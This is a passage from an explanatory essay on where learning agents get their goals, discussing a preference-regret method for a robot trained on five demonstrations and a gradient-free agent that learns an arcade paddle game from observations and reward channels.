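This problem is the starting point for Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*. Their robot agent receives only five demonstrations. It learns to predict a preferred course of events from successful attempts, including its own, so its later successes add to what the expert showed it. It then scores its plans by comparing two predicted rewards:

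score = own reward − (preferred reward − own reward) + a small bonus for uncertainty

The part in brackets is the "preference regret". If the agent expects a reward of 0.4 where the preferred course would bring 1.0, its regret is 0.6 and its score, leaving out the bonus, is −0.2. If it can get 1.2, its regret is negative and its score rises to 1.4. The agent can gain by doing better than the expert, whereas an agent that only imitates is not rewarded for this. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method outperformed other leading methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

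Using only successful attempts removes mistakes that caused a failure but keeps the others, so a robot could still learn to scrape the table while delivering the cup. It also requires someone to define success and provide a reward, which demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Learning from observations alone

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns to play a small arcade game "from, and only from, observations". If it also got its goals from observations alone, it would be an exception to everything above.

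In the game, a ball bounces around a screen of 12 by 9 pixels. The player moves a paddle to keep the ball in play and hit targets at the top. Hitting a central target earns a reward. Missing the ball counts as a loss. So does letting a bomb land on the paddle when the ball isn't there to protect it.

The agent learns in three phases. In the first, it watches 10,000 frames of random play and learns which observations tend to vary together. In the second, it watches short games, also random, and builds a map of which situations lead to which others. It learns only from games that contain a reward. After each one, it deletes penalized situations and those with no known path to or from a rewarded situation within 32 steps. It continues until it has found 64 rewarded situations that can all be reached from one another, which took about 170 games. In the third, it plays the game itself, always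 taking the shortest known path to the next reward.

The agent played perfectly from the start of the third phase. In each of 50 games, it earned 11 rewards, the maximum, and had no losses. When the researchers stopped the second phase after only 32 connected rewarded situations, the agent sometimes missed the ball.

The agent gets its goals through its observations. Of its 111 input channels, 108 are pixels, one gives the position of the paddle, and two report reward and punishment. The learning procedure treats these last two differently, using them to determine which games the agent learns from, which situations it deletes and where it tries to go. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some observations are rewarding and others costly, but they regard this as a property of the kind of agent they want to study.

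Swapping the labels on the two channels would make their role obvious. The first phase would give the same result, because there the agent looks only for patterns and learns from observation alone how the game works. In the second phase, the agent would keep the paths that led to missed balls and exploding bombs, and it would then try to lose.

The method also treats punishment as more than a negative reward. In an ordinary C, a punished outcome has a low probability, and a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. This agent removes every step into a punished state before it starts to plan, so no benefit can outweigh the punishment. An engineer might well want this protection for a robot near a staircase, but would first have to label a fall as a punishment.

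A less visible preference comes from the requirement that rewarded situations lead to one another. The agent looks for a way to keep playing indefinitely, which suits a game where the targets keep coming back. Friston and colleagues say the agent would be very unlikely to learn chess this way, because chess ends at checkmate.
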